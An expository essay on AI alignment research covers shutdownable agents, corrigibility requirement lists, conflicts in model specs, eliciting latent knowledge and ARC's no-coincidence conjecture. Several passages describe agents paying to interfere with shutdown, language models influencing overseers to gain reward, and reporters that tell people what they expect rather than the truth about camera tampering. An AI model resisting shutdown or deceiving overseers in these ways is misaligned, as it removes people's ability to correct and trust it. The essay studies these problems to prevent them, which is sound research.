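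The real world is uncertain, so an agent usually chooses between actions that make different run lengths more or less likely. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for such cases, which Thornley derived from POST and some further conditions. For each possible length, the agent works out how well an action would do in a run of that length. It then adds up the results, ignoring how likely each length is. The rule applies when the actions leave the same lengths possible.

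Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent can leave its shutdown alone or interfere with it:

| | Score if the run is short | Score if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected score | Sum that ignores the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 4 | 10 | 50% | 7 | 14 |
| Interfere | 3 | 9 | 90% | 8.4 | 12 |

Interfering lowers the score by a point at either length but makes the long run more likely. An agent that maximises its expected score interferes, and one that follows Thornley's rule doesn't. The second agent acts roughly as a person might if they were certain that nothing they did could change when they would die.

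One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Say it is due to get X+ and someone offers S instead. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. If someone then offers X in place of S, it may accept that too, and end up with X, which it likes less than X+. If losses like this make agents worse at their jobs, training for competence might gradually fill in the gaps, and the agent would end up with preferences about shutdown after all.

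Defenders of incomplete preferences, Thornley among them, reply that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up X+ will then refuse X. This prevents the loss without completing the agent's preferences, but it also means that the agent always keeps S in this situation, choosing early shutdown over X. If such situations were common in practice, the agent would often behave as if it had preferences about when it shuts down.

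The other main objection is that the agent would be less useful. In one of Cullen and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before its normal shutdown, or press a button that delays the shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4. An agent that picks the length at random gets 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the second coin becomes more valuable. With two lengths and an even choice, though, the loss is never more than half of what the agent could have collected. Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay tax because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you haven't paid. That argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely, and the agent likewise ignores its own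 influence on how long it runs.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer the longer run, which is the preference they want to remove. Thornley has argued that agents trained this way can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this. The objection seems strongest when the agent has to extend its own run to do good work. If people can see that a task needs more time, they can postpone the shutdown themselves.

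### Training agents to have no preference

The training method makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. The agent goes through a series of rounds in identical worlds, and in round i a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds. In round 3, the best coin in another long run earns 0.9, and the best coin in a short run earns 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Dividing by m keeps a long run from earning more just because it offers a bigger coin. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. It does best by choosing a length at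 random and then collecting as much as possible.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried this on simple agents in gridworlds. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to collect coins effectively at each length. The researchers called this result initial evidence. It remained unclear whether more advanced agents would do the same in worlds they had not seen.

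Cullen and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two. With each of two standard training algorithms, agents trained on the new reward scored 0.74 for usefulness, while agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0.67 and 0.64. For neutrality, the new agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, and the ordinary agents scored 0. The ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the new agents from overfitting.

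They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such worlds with five options each. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, and never chose a worse option. They then asked it about situations in which it could gain by influencing a human overseer. A model trained with ordinary rewards did so in 91% of cases, and the new one in 47%. This is a large drop, but 47% is close to what a coin toss would give, and the training had rewarded the model for something very like a coin toss.

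The team's June 2026 post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a larger experiment that dealt with this problem. They trained two bigger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 questions, then tested them on 500 questions about kinds of task absent from training. Another 500 questions had the structure of the table above, in which influencing the shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

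| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

If the models had merely become more random, the probabilities in the second row would have moved towards 0.5. Qwen's went well past 0.5, and Llama's started below it and fell further, which is better evidence that the models had learned something about shutdown. In control questions, Qwen still favoured influencing the shutdown when that gave a better score at every length, as it should. Llama had become reluctant even then, so it had overgeneralised.

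Even so, Thornley's theory predicts an agent that *never* sacrifices anything to change when it shuts down, and Qwen still gave that choice a probability of about 30%. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions, which is much easier to train for than a long task with many chances to interfere with shutdown. And instilling POST reliably may be as hard as making an agent want what people want, in which case POST would be a poor safeguard. The researchers expect POST to be easier to instil because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward, but they have not yet compared the two.

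### Which problem do the solutions solve?

Thornley notes that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues described it, asks for more than he does. A corrigible agent also repairs its shutdown button, lets people modify it, and keeps doing both as it builds other agents. It is therefore worth comparing both proposals with the five requirements from 2015, where U_N is the goal that the programmers don't fully trust:

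| Requirement | Utility indifference | An agent that satisfies POST and follows Thornley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after a press | Met | Won't pay to resist |
| No reason to prevent a press | Can fail if people would press after good news | Won't pay to prevent one |
| No reason to cause a press | Fails in the coin example | Won't pay to cause one |
| Sub-agents and successors also obey | Fails | No guarantee |
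| Otherwise maximise U_N | Maximises what it expects if nobody presses | Only among runs of the same length |

The second row follows from reversing the coin example, in which U_N is worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. Suppose people will press the button if the coin lands heads. If the agent does nothing, the button stays unpressed only after tails, so the agent values doing nothing at 0. If it blocks the button, the coin can land either way without a press, so it values blocking at 5 and therefore blocks the button.

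A reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create sub-agents. The agent will create one if doing so looks worthwhile at every possible trajectory length. But the easiest sub-agent to make is a perfect copy, which would also have no preference about when it shuts down. The agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to keep its sub-agents secret, so people would probably notice them.

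Holtman's agent satisfies all five requirements in a mathematical model. This need not contradict Thornley's theorems, because they also assume conditions that aren't among the five, such as preferences that don't depend on which options are available. Cullen and colleagues group Holtman's design with utility indifference. If it avoids the theorems' conclusions in the same way as utility indifference, it gives up a condition that Soares and colleagues never required.

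When someone revises a list and then satisfies it, we should ask whether they have weakened a requirement or changed the problem. A revision merely weakens a list if everything that satisfied the original also satisfies the new version. Thorstad's list meets this condition. Only when an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe does he require it to shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it before it does something catastrophic.

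These changes suit his purpose of assessing arguments that AI threatens human existence, but not a programmer who wants to correct a system that is merely doing its job badly. Dropping the ban on causing a shutdown also makes the list rely on its competence requirement. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that gets zero reward in shutdown and negative reward everywhere else. It shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

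Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims to satisfy a restated list of requirements that seems to add honesty, which would make the problem harder in that respect. But the new list could still be weaker in other respects, so a proof that it can be satisfied solves the original problem only if the new requirements imply all the original ones.

The fifth requirement needs the most care because it is the only one that requires useful work. An agent that always put safety before its task might satisfy a milder version, such as "do the task when nothing more important is at stake", without maximising U_N. Weakening the requirement this way may be sensible. The programmers included a shutdown button because they didn't trust U_N, so they may not want an agent that maximises it whenever the button is unpressed.

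### Finding conflicts by sampling

The shutdown conflict was easy to derive because the requirements were precise. Companies also publish long lists of requirements in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its language models should behave. Rules like "assume best intentions" are too imprecise for a short proof of contradiction, but researchers can generate many situations and look for ones in which every response breaks a rule.

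In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 410,000 scenarios in which values conflict. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

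Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this range to score every answer. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

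They then had three models from different companies judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. All five answers failed in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When the researchers sorted scenarios by the amount of disagreement, this rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. Disagreement therefore helps to find scenarios where every model fails, although most scenarios with strong disagreement still had at least one answer that passed.

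Zhang and colleagues combined disagreement and compliance to identify different faults in the list:

| Answers | Judges' verdict | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | All fail | Principles contradict each other | A risky request that might be for legitimate research: helping breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks "assume best intentions" |
| Very different | All fail | A principle is open to interpretation | Whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, when the rule is to be "objective" |
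| Similar | All fail | Principles pull in different directions | All five models refuse to write an essay claiming that vaccines do more harm than good |
| Very different | All pass | The list lacks detail | All refuse to explain how to build a gun at home, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe |
| Any | A judge can't decide | The wording is ambiguous | Whether a disclaimer makes an answer safe enough |

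The first two rows look the same in the data, so someone has to read the scenarios to tell them apart.

Five failures also don't establish a contradiction, since a sixth model might have found a good answer. In the vaccine case, Zhang and colleagues argue that the Model Spec allows such an essay, since its instructions include presenting views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. If they are right, a model that wrote the essay could have complied, and the fault lies with the models' training. The list is inconsistent here only if writing the essay would also break a rule, such as the one about factual accuracy.

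A flagged scenario is therefore a good place to start the reduction described earlier. For the risky request, we can keep only the safety rule and "assume best intentions", then check whether any response satisfies both. A full answer breaks the safety rule, and a flat refusal breaks "assume best intentions". But a model might give general information or ask what the research is for. If one of those responses satisfies both principles, the list is consistent and needs only an example of what to do. If neither does, its authors have to decide which principle to give up in that case.

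Judges can also disagree about the rules. Across 5,000 answers, each pair of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time, and the researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one in which everything was accurate. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Deleting a principle wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but OpenAI could resolve it by stating in the Model Spec whether an answer can break the accuracy rule by what it leaves out.

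## When every proposal fails but nothing is proved impossible

Researchers have proved the conflict in the shutdown problem. More often, they have only a series of failed attempts to meet a requirement, which could mean that the requirement is unreasonable or just hard to meet. They can still learn from how the attempts failed, especially if the same counterexample recurs.

### The diamond in the vault

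Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) calls for a reporter that truthfully answers questions using a predictive model's knowledge. In the full version of Christiano and colleagues' example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its central part is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and carries them out.

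Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out what really happens, so the reporter should be able to say whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The requirements are roughly these:

- **Honesty:** the reporter never gives an answer when the model clearly knows a better one.
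- **Cost:** training and running the model take about as much computation as they would without a reporter.
- **Performance:** the model predicts about as well as before.
- **Worst case:** all this holds however training happens to shape the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They avoid most arguments about what counts as knowledge by accepting only clear counterexamples, in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows the answer is wrong.

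To compare reporters, they imagine that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human has a variable for where the diamond is, while the predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter called the *direct translator* finds the diamond among those points and converts the result into human terms. Another, the *human simulator*, answers with whatever a person watching the predicted footage would believe. If someone has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that it is safe.

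So people can describe an honest reporter in this test case, but they lack a training method that reliably produces one. That is a reason not to give up on honesty too soon.

### Better training data

Easy questions can't separate these two reporters, so the obvious remedy is to find questions that the human simulator gets wrong but to which someone knows the right answer.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward. One that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all 100, gets it right but will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

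One proposal is to use AI assistants to teach people the physics. This could fail even if the assistants are honest and helpful, because training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling human science. People might then never catch up with the predictor within the permitted budget, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed person that the budget allows.

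Imitative generalization would give people the best available model of the world. It would search for the change to a person's Bayes net that most improves their predictions, and the person would adopt that change and then label the data. But the best net might have no variable for diamonds, so someone using it could predict the footage but not say what had happened to the diamond.

The same counterexample defeats the first two proposals, because the reporter can always simulate whoever supplies the labels. Improving the labels only changes which person it simulates, much as blocking one bad strategy leads a search to the nearest unblocked one. Christiano and colleagues concluded that training has to depend on how the reporter computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

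The AI assistants' failure also depends on the cost requirement. With an unlimited budget, people might eventually learn everything the predictor knows, and the counterexample would no longer work. The drawback of relaxing this requirement is that developers who didn't want to pay for honesty could build the cheaper system.

### Penalties on the human simulator

A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. Penalizing complicated reporters might therefore favor the translator. The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor's variables become more numerous and less like human concepts, the translation rules get longer, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size. With made-up numbers:

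| Variables in the predictor | Complexity of the direct translator | Complexity of the human simulator | Which one training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

The same large predictor is also a problem for a penalty on computing time, but less clearly, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues thought some clever set of training questions might make the translator reliably faster, but left the question open.

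Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the footage last. A direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator seems to need the finished footage. We could therefore penalize reporters that answer only after the footage is finished.

Suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the thief has not yet decided whether to take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it can tell that either the diamond is safe or people will think it is. It would then finish sooner than an honest reporter. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it.

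The human simulator was also a counterexample to proposals from outside the original team. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is safe in only one, the direct translator gives different answers and the human simulator gives the same one. But a human simulator can vary its answers by choosing at random among the situations a viewer would consider possible.

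Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the requirements than others. At first, Christiano and colleagues thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. Several of their penalties can do that in the simplest cases, so the Breaker had to add a huge predictor or an unusually careful thief to defeat them. Christiano and colleagues took this as progress and said nobody had yet produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

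A single test case that defeated every strategy anyone could think of would be more worrying than a different case for each strategy. Researchers could study that case closely and might conclude that honest answers are impossible there. Christiano and colleagues said they hoped their method would produce either a solution or a case like this.

### Whether a Builder may call a case unrealistic

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real neural network is a tidy Bayes net, but they don't let the Builder use this as a defence. The case involves no contradiction and breaks no law of physics, so a worst-case strategy must work in it. The Builder can still argue that the details of the case don't fit together or that training would produce the honest reporter.

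They give several reasons for this rule. A strategy that works for AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. Simple cases also let researchers test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real model. And nothing about Bayes nets forces a reporter to lie, so it would be odd if a method failed on them but worked on messy real networks.

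Alex Turner objected to this way of working in the discussion of Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He thought the game led people to assume one speculative danger after another until they were exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was a network that first learns by imitation and then earns reward for approaching a diamond. A Breaker can say that the network might learn to care about the reward signal instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that the network would not model its own training in detail at first, so early rewards would strengthen an interest in diamonds, which would then crowd out an interest in the reward signal. He admitted he could be wrong, but he wanted researchers to find out which training conditions make his conjecture true before they gave up on simple methods and designed something elaborate.

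Demski replied that the Builder is free to make this argument. He compared the game to a search in which a counterexample makes one region look less promising, and researchers return to that region if the others turn out worse. He said that people who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly. Turner accepted that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it.

Demski also described a probabilistic version. Suppose the Builder's argument assumes that at least one of ten fair coins will land heads. The Breaker's counterexample is that all ten land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. That may be far too high if the result would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the same counterexample is too improbable to matter. The Breaker can also point out that one counterexample suggests there are others. If there are twenty independent counterexamples,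 each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%.

This is a good defence of the probabilistic game, but the 2021 ELK report uses stricter rules, under which a billion tails would still count as a counterexample. Turner's objection therefore applies to anyone who rejects a practical method just because it fails the worst-case requirement. Christiano and colleagues don't do this, and say that a best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas they had refuted.

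Turner and Demski still disagreed about experiments. Turner expected them to remove a lot of the uncertainty. Demski allowed the Builder to answer a counterexample by testing the assumption it challenges, but he doubted that results from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. We can use a counterexample to identify the assumption that most needs testing, but not to predict how far the test result will generalize.

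### How to troll a mathematician

Sometimes researchers have an impossibility proof, but it rules out fewer designs than it seems to. This happened with the requirement that nobody can manipulate, or "troll", a reasoner by choosing which theorems to prove to it. Demski worried less about a malicious informant than about a reasoner that misleads itself by choosing what to prove next.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a large class of reasoners fails this requirement. In the simplest version, a computer can calculate the reasoner's probabilities exactly, and when the reasoner learns a theorem, it rules out every possibility in which the theorem is false. Let A be a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A troll who wants to lower the probability of A can proceed like this:

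1. Look for a statement B such that "A implies B" is a theorem, but the reasoner thinks B has at most a 50% chance of being true if A is.
2. There must be one. Otherwise, assuming A, the reasoner would give more than 50% to everything that A proves and less than 50% to everything that A refutes. A program could then use the reasoner's probabilities to separate the two groups, and a relative of Gödel's theorem shows that no program can do this.
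3. Prove "A implies B" to the reasoner. It rules out the possibility that A is true and B is false, which made up at least half of A's probability. The odds of A are now at most half what they were.
4. A computer can still calculate the new probabilities, so there is another suitable B. Repeat as often as desired.
5. To raise the probability of A, do the same to "not A".

If A's probability starts at 1/2 and each theorem halves its odds, the probability falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, reaching 1/1,025 after ten theorems. Twenty theorems of the opposite kind then raise it to 1,024/1,025.

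The requirement looked hopeless for a while. According to *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, the result holds whether the reasoner updates on a theorem itself or on the fact that the theorem is provable, and even a troll with limited computing power can probably succeed. But in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski wrote that the trolling theorem cast doubt on the conditions he had imposed on the reasoner's beliefs about provability. He had added some of them hoping they would be enough for a solution, without showing that a solution needed them.

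Sam Eisenstat's construction changes what the reasoner treats as evidence. In outline, the reasoner imagines a source that asserts statements one at a time, picking them at random according to fixed weights that add up to 1 and skipping any that contradict what it has already said. The probability of A is the chance that the source will eventually assert A rather than "not A". When the reasoner hears "A implies B", it updates on the source having just asserted it.

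This breaks step 3 of the troll's argument. The reasoner doesn't treat A and B as already true or false, so it has no set of possibilities from which to remove half of A's probability. A new assertion only limits what the source can assert later. As long as A doesn't contradict anything asserted so far, the chance that the source asserts A next is at least A's weight. If A and "not A" each have a weight of 5%, the probability of A stays between 5% and 95% until the source settles whether A is true, whatever the troll proves.

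The source avoids only contradictions that follow from the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can check. *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that the probabilities still become fully coherent in the limit if the reasoner eventually hears every logical truth.

This construction meets the original requirement, but a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that a weaker form of trolling remains. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 99 statements can have a weight above 1%. For nearly all the others, the probability could still swing from below 1% to above 99% and back. The construction is therefore a solution if it is enough for each statement to have fixed limits, however wide, but ruling out large swings for every statement is still an open problem.

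### Testing a requirement before meeting it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later took another approach to the vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The aim is to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to do this by understanding why the model normally expects to see a diamond and flagging any prediction it reaches in a different way. In the vault example, an honest reporter would also reveal the tampering, so this is a weaker requirement than ELK.

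But the new requirement might also be impossible to meet. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether a model could produce the same prediction in two quite different ways that no efficient method can tell apart. It calls this possibility a serious problem for many approaches to alignment, but also suggests four ways to deal with tampering despite it.

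The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies in its plans on the belief that whatever a network does, some explanation exists in its structure. Researchers can ask whether such explanations exist in a simpler setting, instead of trying to explain a large network and perhaps failing for years. Eric Neyman described one such setting in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

Neyman started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof. To make this precise, Neyman used reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Each circuit turns one string of 3n bits into another. The coincidence is that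 no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

If n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has about a 1 in a million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million to do so. The chance that none does is 1 in a number with about 455,000 digits. The number of possible circuits of the size that Neyman suggests has at most about 70,000 digits, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have this property by luck.

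Yet some circuits do. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones, which is an obvious explanation. The conjecture says that every circuit with the property has an explanation that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a fast program, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a fairly short "advice string", and:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice string makes the verifier accept;
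- for 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that whenever a "yes" answer to a puzzle has evidence that a computer can check quickly, a "no" answer does too. Most experts and ARC think this is false. The 99% version lets the verifier accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, some circuits leave the first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. About 37% of these have the property by chance, so the verifier has to accept advice that points out the unchanged bits. It will then also accept the other 63%, which is allowed because such circuits are rare.

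Neyman's team tested earlier versions of the conjecture much as one tests a list of requirements with degenerate proposals. In one version, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it output 1 each time. That would satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, so the team changed the property to one that a verifier can't check with a few samples. Neyman still thought the current version was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

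### What the conjecture could settle

ARC says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense, and change direction. It would first have to check that the failure wasn't due to an accident of wording.

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a suitable advice string exists, not that anyone can find it. A verifier might also accept for reasons that don't amount to an explanation. ARC expects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some huge circuit has the property by luck. The best evidence for the conjecture might be a particular verifier that nobody manages to fool.

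The evidence so far is thin. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC researchers reported that small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure, but this is weak evidence about large ones. They also said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reply was that ARC expects explanations only for coincidences that are too unlikely to have happened by chance, given the number of possibilities. For example, if 1,024 possibilities each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and those need no explanation.

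*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* may make the conjecture easier to attack. It proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. Refuting one of those versions would show that the conjecture or the extra assumption is false.

The conjecture still appears to be open in 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated it in 2023 and had stopped working directly on it before Neyman published it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a move in 2025 to the more concrete goal of learning about a network's outputs more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC now has a method that does this for a simple type of network, on average over random weights.

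Trained networks are not random, though, so the method also needs information about the structure that training has created. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author speaks only for himself, says researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. It says good toy examples would be "a huge win" and continued failure "a huge red flag". Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold, and nobody has managed to state the problem as a precise conjecture.

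He also describes a more modest requirement: ARC now hopes to explain a network given its training history, rather than any network from its weights alone. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from the code except what the program outputs. If someone did this to a network, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record structure as it appears.

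### What to do with an unmet requirement

What people should do with a requirement that nobody has met depends on what they have learned from the failures:

| What people have found | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They can describe a good solution in the test cases, but no method reliably finds it | Keep the requirement and look for a new kind of method | Honest answers about the diamond |
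| The counterexamples are possible but very improbable | Keep the worst-case requirement for research, and weaken it to an acceptable level of risk for practical decisions | Demski's coins |
| An impossibility proof assumes something the list never asked for | Keep the requirement and drop the assumption | Eisenstat's reasoner |
| The requirement is too vague to test, or part of it is out of reach | Reformulate it, and check that it still serves its purpose | Explaining a network with the help of its training history |
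| Nobody knows whether anything can meet it | Suspend it, and say what result would settle the matter | An explanation for everything a network does |

Suspending a requirement means that nobody relies on meeting it while research continues into whether it can be met. For example, a developer who suspended honest reporting could not safely use the vault system as described, because its plans are too complicated for people to check. They could instead restrict the system to plans people can follow, and accept that it might protect the diamond less well.
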